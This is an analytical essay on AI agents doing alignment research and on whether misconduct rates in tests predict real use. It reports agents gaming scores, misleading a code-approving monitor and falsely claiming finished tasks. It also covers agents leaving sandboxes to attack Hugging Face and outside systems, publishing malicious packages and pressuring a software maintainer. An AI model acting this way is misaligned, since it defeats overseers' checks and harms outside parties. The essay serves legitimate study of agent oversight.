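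A better experiment would use four groups of agents: one sees a working cheat, one learns that the system accepts such work, one gets both pieces of information, and one gets neither. No group would be told about penalties. Before each agent starts, a copy of it would be asked whether the rules allow the cheat. If agents merely imitate, cheating should rise while the copies still answer "no". If their beliefs about the rules change, the answers should change too, although models do not always describe their own reasons accurately.

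Diffusion of responsibility should depend on how many others could act, even if nobody has cheated. It does not seem to explain the first cheats in Vaid's teams, because team size made little difference when the record was empty. None of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Diffusion of responsibility fits the sepsis results better, since telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help, but putting one of them in charge of it often did.

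Researchers could directly test whether agents neglect faults more in larger teams by planting a fault in a team's shared work, making sure every agent has read about it, and varying only the number of agents able to fix it. If each agent becomes less likely to report or repair the fault as the team grows, unread messages and imitation cannot be the reason.

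## AI systems that do alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. AI companies have more ideas for this research than their researchers can test, so they have begun to give some of the work to research agents. Mistakes matter more here than in most research because developers use the results to correct or judge other AI systems. Suppose an agent wrongly reports that a training method stops models from lying. The developer may train the next model with that method and then believe what the model says. If that model also does alignment research, it may pass the error on to a third model.

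*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early agent that does alignment research. It fine-tunes models to reduce faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. Anthropic has since published two larger studies of what it calls automated alignment researchers.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported how nine agents running Opus 4.6 worked on a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model labels examples, such as which of two chat replies is better, and often gets them wrong. A larger model has to learn from these labels and end up better than its teacher. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

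PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is what the larger model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the PGR is 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two co-authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit to the test as often as they liked, so some of that score probably came from selecting lucky results. The results on other data are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

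Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. That method had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the trial is weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

The team had removed the answers from the agents' machines and balanced the data to eliminate obvious shortcuts. The agents still found four kinds of reward hack, none of which the authors had predicted:

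- They found patterns that gave away the labels. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
- In coding, they wrote tests and ran the programs whose correctness the student was supposed to judge.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one.
- They extracted answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

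Anthropic disqualified the hacked entries it detected. When it patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

The first kind of hack is particularly hard to detect because it can pass a test on new data. The most common answer is usually correct on unfamiliar mathematics problems too, and Wen and colleagues found that methods based on such patterns passed their tests on harder or different material. These methods label the problems correctly but provide no information about how to learn from a weak supervisor, and someone has to read the method to notice this.

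### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents the more practical job of training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. Public benchmarks already measure these behaviours, which include sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request worded to get around the model's refusals), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page) and reward hacking.

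Five agents running Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and its teammates' results, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, its overall score is zero.

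Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation. Petri is the best of these tests because the team used the held-out benchmark to choose which method to report but did not use Petri to choose anything.

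Several design choices made the scores harder to game:

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean over several benchmarks | Fitting a method to one benchmark | The benchmarks may share a blind spot |
| Agents submit a trained model, not predictions, and cannot read the test data | Memorising answers or extracting them one by one | Agents can resubmit a model and hope for a lucky score |
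| An AI monitor reads the code before training | Using benchmark data or a stronger model's answers | Agents tried to disguise banned data |
| A description of the method, frozen before training | Inventing a rationale after seeing the result | None reported |
| Three tests of general ability | Making a model safer by making it less capable | Only large losses count |

The ability tests were the loosest of these. They covered knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, with 200 to 300 questions each, so a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten are unlikely to be, so the fixes probably made the models worse at following instructions.

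Chen and colleagues added a stricter check when they moved to larger models. Twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten aspects of safety at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, scored by Petri. A model can easily look safe by refusing more requests, so the team rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The highest score was 21.6 among accepted versions and 48.0 among rejected ones. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed this check. Without it, the agents would have delivered a less useful model that appeared to have improved more than twice as much. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this problem, whereas Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of their agents' hacks.

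Higher benchmark scores did not always mean safer behaviour. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The mid-ranked methods therefore achieved most of the improvement in safety. Benchmark gains beyond that point may have been specific to the benchmarks, or the small models may have been about as safe as they could get. Only four methods were audited for each failure, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

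After the runs, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. The search found no cheating in the reported methods. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misconduct in its reasoning. That assumption may not be safe, since the previous model, Opus 4.7, usually wrote no reasoning when it cheated in AISI's tests.

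### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human baseline came from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the researchers only wrote proposals. They could not run an experiment, look at the score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero. A good idea can fail because of one badly chosen setting, so the contest is better evidence of the value of trying things out than of who has better ideas. Chen and colleagues also do not treat it as a direct comparison.

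In their other, fairer experiment, they started 30 runs from the human proposals and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups could revise their methods, and they performed about equally well, so an expert's starting idea gave the agents no visible advantage, at least on these tasks. In the April study, by contrast, giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a great deal, because agents without one quickly settled on similar ideas.

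Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. This is the arrangement in which an error would matter most. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but Petri was both the target and the test, so the result lacks the independent check of the main experiment. It also covers only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would persist after further training on other tasks.

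### The argument from undetected error

All of this depends on having a measure to improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at AISI consider what happens without one. They describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to research the next. At every step, the agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the new model is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this assessment can be convincing and disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

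The first premise is that the assessment requires many hard-to-supervise tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success, and it is hard to supervise if people also make systematic errors when judging the result. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a much more capable model is hard to supervise, because nobody can safely put that model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens.

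Combining evidence from several studies is also hard, because the studies may share an assumption. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each has a 20% chance of missing it in a model that is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and none can detect scheming if it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Treating the studies as independent could therefore make the conclusion far too confident, even if every study was done competently.

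The second premise is that agents' errors are harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. They produce more work than people can read carefully, and copies of one model are likely to make the same errors. Eventually, agents' arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow.

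The third premise is that alignment research, unlike most fields, cannot count on later work to expose such errors in time, because a developer who trusts a wrong assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Agents would therefore have to do the hard tasks well the first time.

The last premise is that nobody knows how to train AI agents to do so. Rewarding agents for work that people approve of would also reward convincing errors. Researchers could instead train agents on easier, related tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but to check whether it did, they would need to be able to judge the hard task. The other main option is scalable oversight, which breaks a difficult judgement into parts for people to check, for example by having two AI systems debate the answer. Some parts will still be difficult to judge, and existing methods do not properly account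 for pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

### How the premises fare against Anthropic's results

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments supports the claim that research can mislead without any scheming. They had a team of agents reduce a model's vulnerability to prompt injection, and scored the work on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model slightly worse. The agents had done what they were asked, and anyone who saw only the first number would have believed that they had largely fixed the problem. Chen and colleagues found the error easily because they had other benchmarks for the same failure.

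Chen and colleagues deliberately picked failures that are not hard to supervise, so the study does not test whether much of alignment research is hard to supervise. It does show that a useful part of the field can be automated without solving the harder part. People still did the fuzzy work of choosing the ten failures, inspecting about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark, and deciding which side effects to check for.

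There is little evidence that people judge such matters systematically badly, rather than just inconsistently. Bowkis and colleagues rely mostly on the history of science, such as the long belief in the aether, a substance thought to carry light. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often disagree about which safety proposals are better. This suggests that the task is fuzzy, but disagreement alone does not show that the majority is usually wrong.

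The results are mixed on whether errors are harder to find. The agents used familiar methods. Of their proposals for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on published work. Wen and colleagues report that they understood and checked their agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to devise such solutions themselves. But agents that all follow the same literature will share its mistakes. In the August study, Claude models did the research, approved the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and scored the audits, so a weakness common to them could have gone unnoticed at every stage.

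One objection to the premise about trial and error is that companies release models in small steps and learn from minor misbehaviour before it becomes serious. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on today's models, whose misalignment is often easy to catch, but doubt that the methods will still work on models more capable than people. Methods that carry over to a model 4.7 times larger are encouraging, but that is a small step compared with the step to models more capable than people.

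Neither Anthropic study trained agents for hard-to-supervise work. Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually teach agents to evaluate fuzzier research, though the one method tried at production scale had no measurable effect. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay that is more hopeful about automation, proposes letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition helps rule out lucky results, but it does not expose a flawed assumption that every repetition shares. For example, ten teams repeating the prompt-injection experiment with the same single benchmark might all have reported success.

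### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (Arcadia Impact, August 2026) describes what happened when an AI safety organisation used such agents for its own projects. Four to six Claude agents worked on each task, usually for about 16 hours, and made a couple of hundred submissions. They could read each other's work, and a leaderboard ranked the submissions by their score on held-out data.

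To find out what the agents were trying to do, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without competition. A judge model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched the researcher's intention.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked, made-up concepts without making it incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor and another had begun to optimise directly against the held-out score. A third decided that the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to get a lucky score. The overall result was still good, which may be why the researcher didn't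 notice these problems.

The second task was to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, which the team had not intended. The agents then devised their own harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far its most successful run, although the agents' reports became so full of private jargon that the team had trouble checking them.

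In the third run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and model judges scored the drafts. The agents soon discovered that the same text could score 3.0 or 5.75. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because they kept resubmitting it and waiting for a better score. The team asked them to try something new, changed how the score was calculated and gave them a draft by the human researcher to build on. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. Their original instructions were to maximise the score, so they were partly choosing between conflicting instructions.

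The check-ins also revealed good work the researcher had missed. In a rerun of the third task, one agent restarted with an empty context, stopped resubmitting its rivals' work and collected data from an online forum for alignment research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to prioritizing its score.

The three runs show that a well-informed researcher can overlook gaming and that agents can do useful research after a score has stopped guiding them. They cannot show how often either happens, particularly since Arcadia Impact selected them as illustrations. They also cannot show that the saturated score caused the second run's success, because the three tasks differed in almost every other way. For example, backdoors can be tested by experiment, whereas the blog post had a fixed conclusion and no clear standard of evidence. Arcadia Impact suspects that asking for a one-sided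 argument encouraged the cheating. A better test would run one task many times, half with a score that the agents can still improve and half with one already at its maximum.

A rerun of the second task with one fewer agent went much the same way, as did a rerun of the third with Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5 and no human interventions. Both patterns therefore seem to come from the tasks and their scoring more than from chance, though one rerun of each is a small sample. The check-ins are also uncertain evidence, because asking the agent how it would behave without a competition hints at the answer the researchers are looking for.

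There is much better evidence that agents submit repeatedly to get a lucky score. This behavior appeared in two of Arcadia Impact's three tasks and made up two-thirds of the cheating that Chen and colleagues detected. Wen and colleagues' agents did something similar with random seeds. A leaderboard could show a method's average score instead of its best, which would make it pointless to resubmit an identical method. An agent could still change one minor setting and call the result a new method, so the final comparison would also need data that the agents had never received a score on.

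## Whether test results carry over to real use

Nearly all the rates of misconduct so far come from tasks that researchers built in order to measure it. Someone who wants to leave an agent working overnight needs a different number, the rate in ordinary work, which is the product of two quantities:

rate in ordinary work = share of runs that offer a chance to cheat × share of those chances that the agent takes

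Suppose an agent takes a planted shortcut in half of its test runs. If 2% of everyday runs contain a similar shortcut and the agent behaves the same way there, it will cheat in 1% of everyday runs. The test measures only the 50% rate, not how often shortcuts appear in real work, and the agent may be more or less likely to take one there than in the test.

### Reasons a test can mislead

A test can exaggerate misconduct because its designers create the temptation, often by leaving no honest way to succeed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude kept raising the alarm about an apparently unsafe model after a simulated version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The researchers had constructed the whole conflict, so the Bureau questions what such findings can prove. Anthropic presents similar case studies as concrete examples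 of abstract threats, which help developers measure related failures. An example can do that even if the situation almost never arises. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, go further, arguing that tests for scheming may show behaviour that does not occur in real settings.

Tests can also make agents look better than they are. Benchmark designers check their scoring, which a busy researcher may not do. A real project can also give an agent passwords and access to shared storage and other people's data, which it could damage. A narrow goal can make an agent look worse, because it encourages the agent to pursue the score by any means, or better, because it leaves out duties that the agent might neglect in a real job.

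*Agents of Chaos* describes a study closer to ordinary use, in which twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents for two weeks, sometimes normally and sometimes as attackers. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The study presents eleven selected cases, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

### The incidents of 2026

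In July, agents running on OpenAI models left an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in an internal service they could all reach. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible.

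Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check.

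OpenAI's customers use its models with a system prompt, a scaffold and automatic checks that this test left out. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the production prompt and scaffold could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A test without them can therefore greatly overstate the risk in the finished product. It may better reflect the risk in a developer's own research, where agents can also run with fewer safeguards. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI's offices independently investigating the models' behaviour, and METR (2026) published their findings.

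In September, Anthropic assessed four of its own incidents, involving seven runs of four Claude models. All seven runs were cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, and then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

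Anthropic reported three of these incidents in July and blamed them mainly on operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. It has since concluded that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

The third set of cases is milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a fee or access token, and evading the limits of its web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

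| Incidents | Where they arose | Type of task | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Training and tests | Mainly cybersecurity | Reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised messages, goals adopted from other agents, and missing safeguards |
| Anthropic, assessed in September | Tests | Cybersecurity | Biased reasoning and recklessness, with no single root cause in training |
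| Anthropic, reported in October | Tests and internal use | Various, on real websites | Minimal impact, and much less serious than the September cases |

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the October cases came from a review that started with cybersecurity tests and later covered other runs with possible internet access. Anthropic was still scanning its internal use when it published its report. It did not give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so these cases cannot show how often such incidents happen in tests or in internal use.

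The September investigation produced two accurate but very different figures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, spanning six runs. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs. The first figure depends mostly on how rarely the circumstances arose, and the second on what the model did once they had. The 82% is also probably higher than it would be in a fixed environment, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

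Few of these incidents resemble research, but research agents often face tasks they cannot complete, since many hypotheses are false and many methods don't work. Anthropic also ran simulations of ordinary software, data and machine learning work in which the agent could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The behaviour is therefore not limited to hacking exercises, although the newest models tested showed much less of it.

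### Suspicion can raise or lower the rate

A model that suspects it is being tested may conclude that someone is judging its conduct, or that nothing around it is real. Believing that they are being judged seems to make models behave better. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated far less when a line in the environment identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

The second belief can make them behave worse. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had written that the systems or people it was dealing with were fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about a third of their runs, again only after calling the environment a simulation. As Anthropic points out, it was a simulation, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have held back from real targets.

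During the incident, Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed the outputs from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed part of the run with stronger evidence that the target was real. When it was about to commit to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often.

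This suggests that the model's belief that it was in a simulation was partly an excuse. The model did drop its original plan when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

In the same experiments, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. An agent that obeys a rule in a short test may therefore ignore it hours into a real project.

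An agent may suspect it is being tested even during everyday research, because a real machine learning project has a dataset, a metric and often a sandbox, and so can look just like a benchmark. An agent that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake could make that mistake in real work, as Mythos 5 did.

### Mitchell and Hobbhahn

Outside researchers disagree about how much such incidents reveal about the agents. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker asked two of these researchers about another case, which AISI reported in August. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity test and turned off the developers' safety filters. Agents went beyond the test's intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the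 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, the agent invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blames the set-up, in which people built the agents to find exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Stokel-Walker. Describing this as an AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made it possible, and Mitchell sees a more immediate danger in people who deliberately equip agents to do harm.

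Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that the agents repeatedly chose useful routes that nobody had authorised. Models from several developers did this, which suggests that the problem is hard to fix and not specific to one company's training. Hobbhahn notes that the companies have failed to prevent it despite enormous financial incentives, but considers the science too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

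Much of the evidence fits Mitchell's account. In Anthropic's four incidents, for example, the instructions never specified which systems the agents could attack. But some of AISI's agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, and one OpenAI agent called its attack "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. *AI Safety* (2026) finds that agents in many of the incidents similarly seemed to sense that they were doing something bad and then rationalised it.

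If Mitchell is right, an agent doing ordinary work, such as cleaning a dataset, should rarely break into anything, while Hobbhahn's account predicts that it may take a forbidden route whenever one is useful. The October cases and the simulations of ordinary coding work favour Hobbhahn somewhat, because nobody had asked those agents to attack anyone. They also suggest that the agents' behaviour is usually much milder in ordinary work than in a hacking exercise.

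### Cheating learned in training

Test results would matter more for real use if cheating on a score made a model more likely to misbehave in other ways. In August, Anthropic published a study of a version of Opus 4.8 it had deliberately trained in flawed environments that encouraged reward hacking. The model then crossed boundaries in situations unlike those it was trained in.

In September, Anthropic compared a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat with its regular models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Each model had a task with no honest solution and could find notes from other agents explaining how to carry out the attack. The version trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (error range 26% to 52%), while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other regular models never did. That range implies about 50 runs. If each regular model also had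 about 50 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The large difference in behavior between the two versions of Opus 4.8 is good evidence that heavy training on cheating can have wider effects. It doesn't show that the smaller amount of cheating in normal training has such effects. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its regular models, but has not confirmed this. The biased reasoning it found in training did not become more common as training went on.

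OpenAI found more support for a link. Training rewarded attempts to probe hidden files and system settings, and these attempts became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. However, OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the incident, and it reports no comparison with a model trained without such rewards.

Other studies suggest the effect has limits. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models that had learned to exploit coding tasks attempted sabotage in 12% of runs of a safety-research test. It also describes a study of reward-seeking models, which found no evidence of general self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to look for other problems, but we cannot use it to predict which ones will appear or how often.

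### 3,607 reports from users

User complaints come from real work, so they avoid the artificiality of tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a searchable collection of 3,607 such reports. It draws on posts from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, which a language model sorted into fourteen overlapping categories. The published figures exclude posts from X and reports with classifier confidence below 0.9. The site describes its contents as reports, not verified events.

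The two largest categories are overeagerness (43.4%) and "other misalignment" (43.1%). Only 6.0% of the reports are labeled "reward hacking". Adding the labels for metric spoofing and test tampering brings the total to at most 349 reports, just under 10%. The accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, nevertheless describes the whole collection as examples of reward hacking. It defines the term broadly enough to include agents that override a user's permissions to finish a task and agents that only appear to have finished one.

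The collection cannot give a rate because nobody knows how many runs the reports came from. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs and its use doubles, the number of reports will probably double, although the agent is no worse. People are also more likely to post about a deleted drive than about a skipped test, so the 3.4% of reports that the classifier rated as severe is a poor guide to how severe incidents usually are. For research, underreporting of harmful incidents may be a worse problem. A false result that looks right is among the most harmful things an agent can produce, and users cannot report it if they never notice it.

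The collection is still useful as evidence of what agents do outside evaluations. If even a few of the 45 reports of test tampering are accurate, agents do tamper with tests in ordinary work. The reports can also give benchmark designers realistic situations to copy. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller but more selective, with 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Each case is scored for how far the agent overstepped and how much it tried to hide. In 25 of them, the agent did both.

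### Measuring the same model in both settings

Mythos Preview already allows a rough comparison between tests and real use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on its system card, gives a rate of 18–25% in one test of destructive behaviour. Anthropic's automatic monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, but they aren't directly comparable because a completion is a single output, and an agent can produce hundreds of them in a run. With 264 completions per run, the median number of commands in HackBench, up to 2.6% of runs could contain a violation. That is much closer to the 7.8% of runs in which AISI found the same model trying to cheat. The tests also covered different behaviour, and the monitor may have missed some cases.

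A proper comparison would keep the model version, scaffold, permissions and definition of misconduct the same in tests and real use. A laboratory that already uses research agents could mix a random sample of its everyday runs with benchmark runs. Judges with access to the files, but not told where each run came from, would then record whether it offered a chance to cheat and whether the agent cheated. If test results carry over, agents that have a chance to cheat should do so at about the same rate in both settings.

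The sample would have to be large, since measuring a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 everyday runs. Natural chances to cheat may also be rare, so the laboratory could, with the researchers' consent, plant the same shortcut in real projects and in a benchmark, and remove it before anyone relied on the results. Only the setting would then differ, so the comparison would also show how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. Repeating the experiment with several models would show whether the benchmark at least ranks them correctly, even if its rates are too high or too low.

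Developers have most of the logs needed for such a study. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that they report any concerning behaviour they see in internal use, with a deliberately low threshold. For this comparison, the reports would also need to include the number of runs examined, which Anthropic left out in October.

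## When research agents could be left unsupervised

"Unsupervised" can describe several arrangements, which differ in how much of the work a person sees:

| What the person does | Example | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each step | A coding agent that asks before it runs a command | A harmful command that looks routine |
| Checks at intervals | The ten-week architecture search, where a person watched for one to two hours a day in active phases | Mistakes the agent builds on between checks |
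| Checks only the result | An overnight run of Karpathy's autoresearch | A bad method behind a good result |
| Checks nothing | A pipeline that trains the next model with whichever method scored highest | Anything the software misses |

Closer supervision takes more of a person's time but does not always catch more problems. The median run in HackBench has 264 commands. At 30 seconds each, approving them all would take over two hours, and most people would stop reading carefully long before the end. Someone who only tests the finished model on data the agent never saw may catch more false results.

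It therefore makes little sense to call an agent ready for unsupervised use in general, because readiness also depends on the task and how the work is checked. Agents differ in how often they cheat on the same scenarios. In Gray Swan's, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. The task also matters, as the agents in BaitBench hacked five times as often with recurring users as with coin-flip labels.

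The effect of the check is easiest to see in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers, nearly half of them with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it can catch a wrong sign that a reader could easily miss.

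### The case against, and three objections

The case against leaving research agents unsupervised has three premises:

- Agents sometimes return wrong or gamed work.
- The output alone often does not show it.
- The error can be costly.

Where all three hold, someone has to examine more than the output before relying on it. Each premise faces a serious objection.

Some of the newest models cheat much less than their predecessors did on Gray Swan's test. But violation rates rose between some generations on ODCV-Bench, and a model that cheats less does not necessarily make fewer honest mistakes. None of the six models in Epoch AI's November test met the standard for employees on any task. Prasad and colleagues note that the same agent took a shortcut on some tasks but not on others with an identical structure. They find this hopeful, because better training or instructions might shift a random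 tendency. It also means that a run without a shortcut is only weak evidence that the agent won't take one in the next run.

The objection to the second premise is that a computer can check some results completely, so people need only the output. This is correct, and the case against unsupervised use largely fails for such work. The objection leaves open how much research is of this kind.

A fair reply to the third premise is that human researchers also make mistakes and cheat, yet science still makes progress. An agent should be judged against the work people would have done, not perfection. Data leakage is common in published science, and developers of one Terminal-Bench entry hid encrypted solutions in their program. However, none of the studies of agent misconduct measured people on the same research with the same definitions, so we cannot tell whether agents or people have the higher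 rate of misconduct.

Even if agents and human researchers had the same rates of error and misconduct, the harm could differ. Copies of one model can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of projects within days, while human researchers tend to make different ones. A scientist who invents data also risks their career, and agents face no obvious equivalent. However, agents leave a record of every command, which makes their work easier to audit. Many errors also do little harm, such as wasting a night of GPU time training a small model that nobody will use.

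### The arithmetic of small rates

An agent that rarely cheats can still cheat at least once in a large project. If it cheats in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 runs is 1 − (1 − p)^100. For p = 0.008, Gray Swan's rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, this is about 55%. For p = 0.041, the rate for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, it is about 98%. To have a 90% chance of no cheating in 100 runs, a laboratory would need an agent that cheats in only about 0.1% of runs.

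Now add a check that catches a share r of the cases. The rate of undetected cheating falls to p(1 − r) per run, which changes the chance of at least one undetected case in 100 runs as follows:
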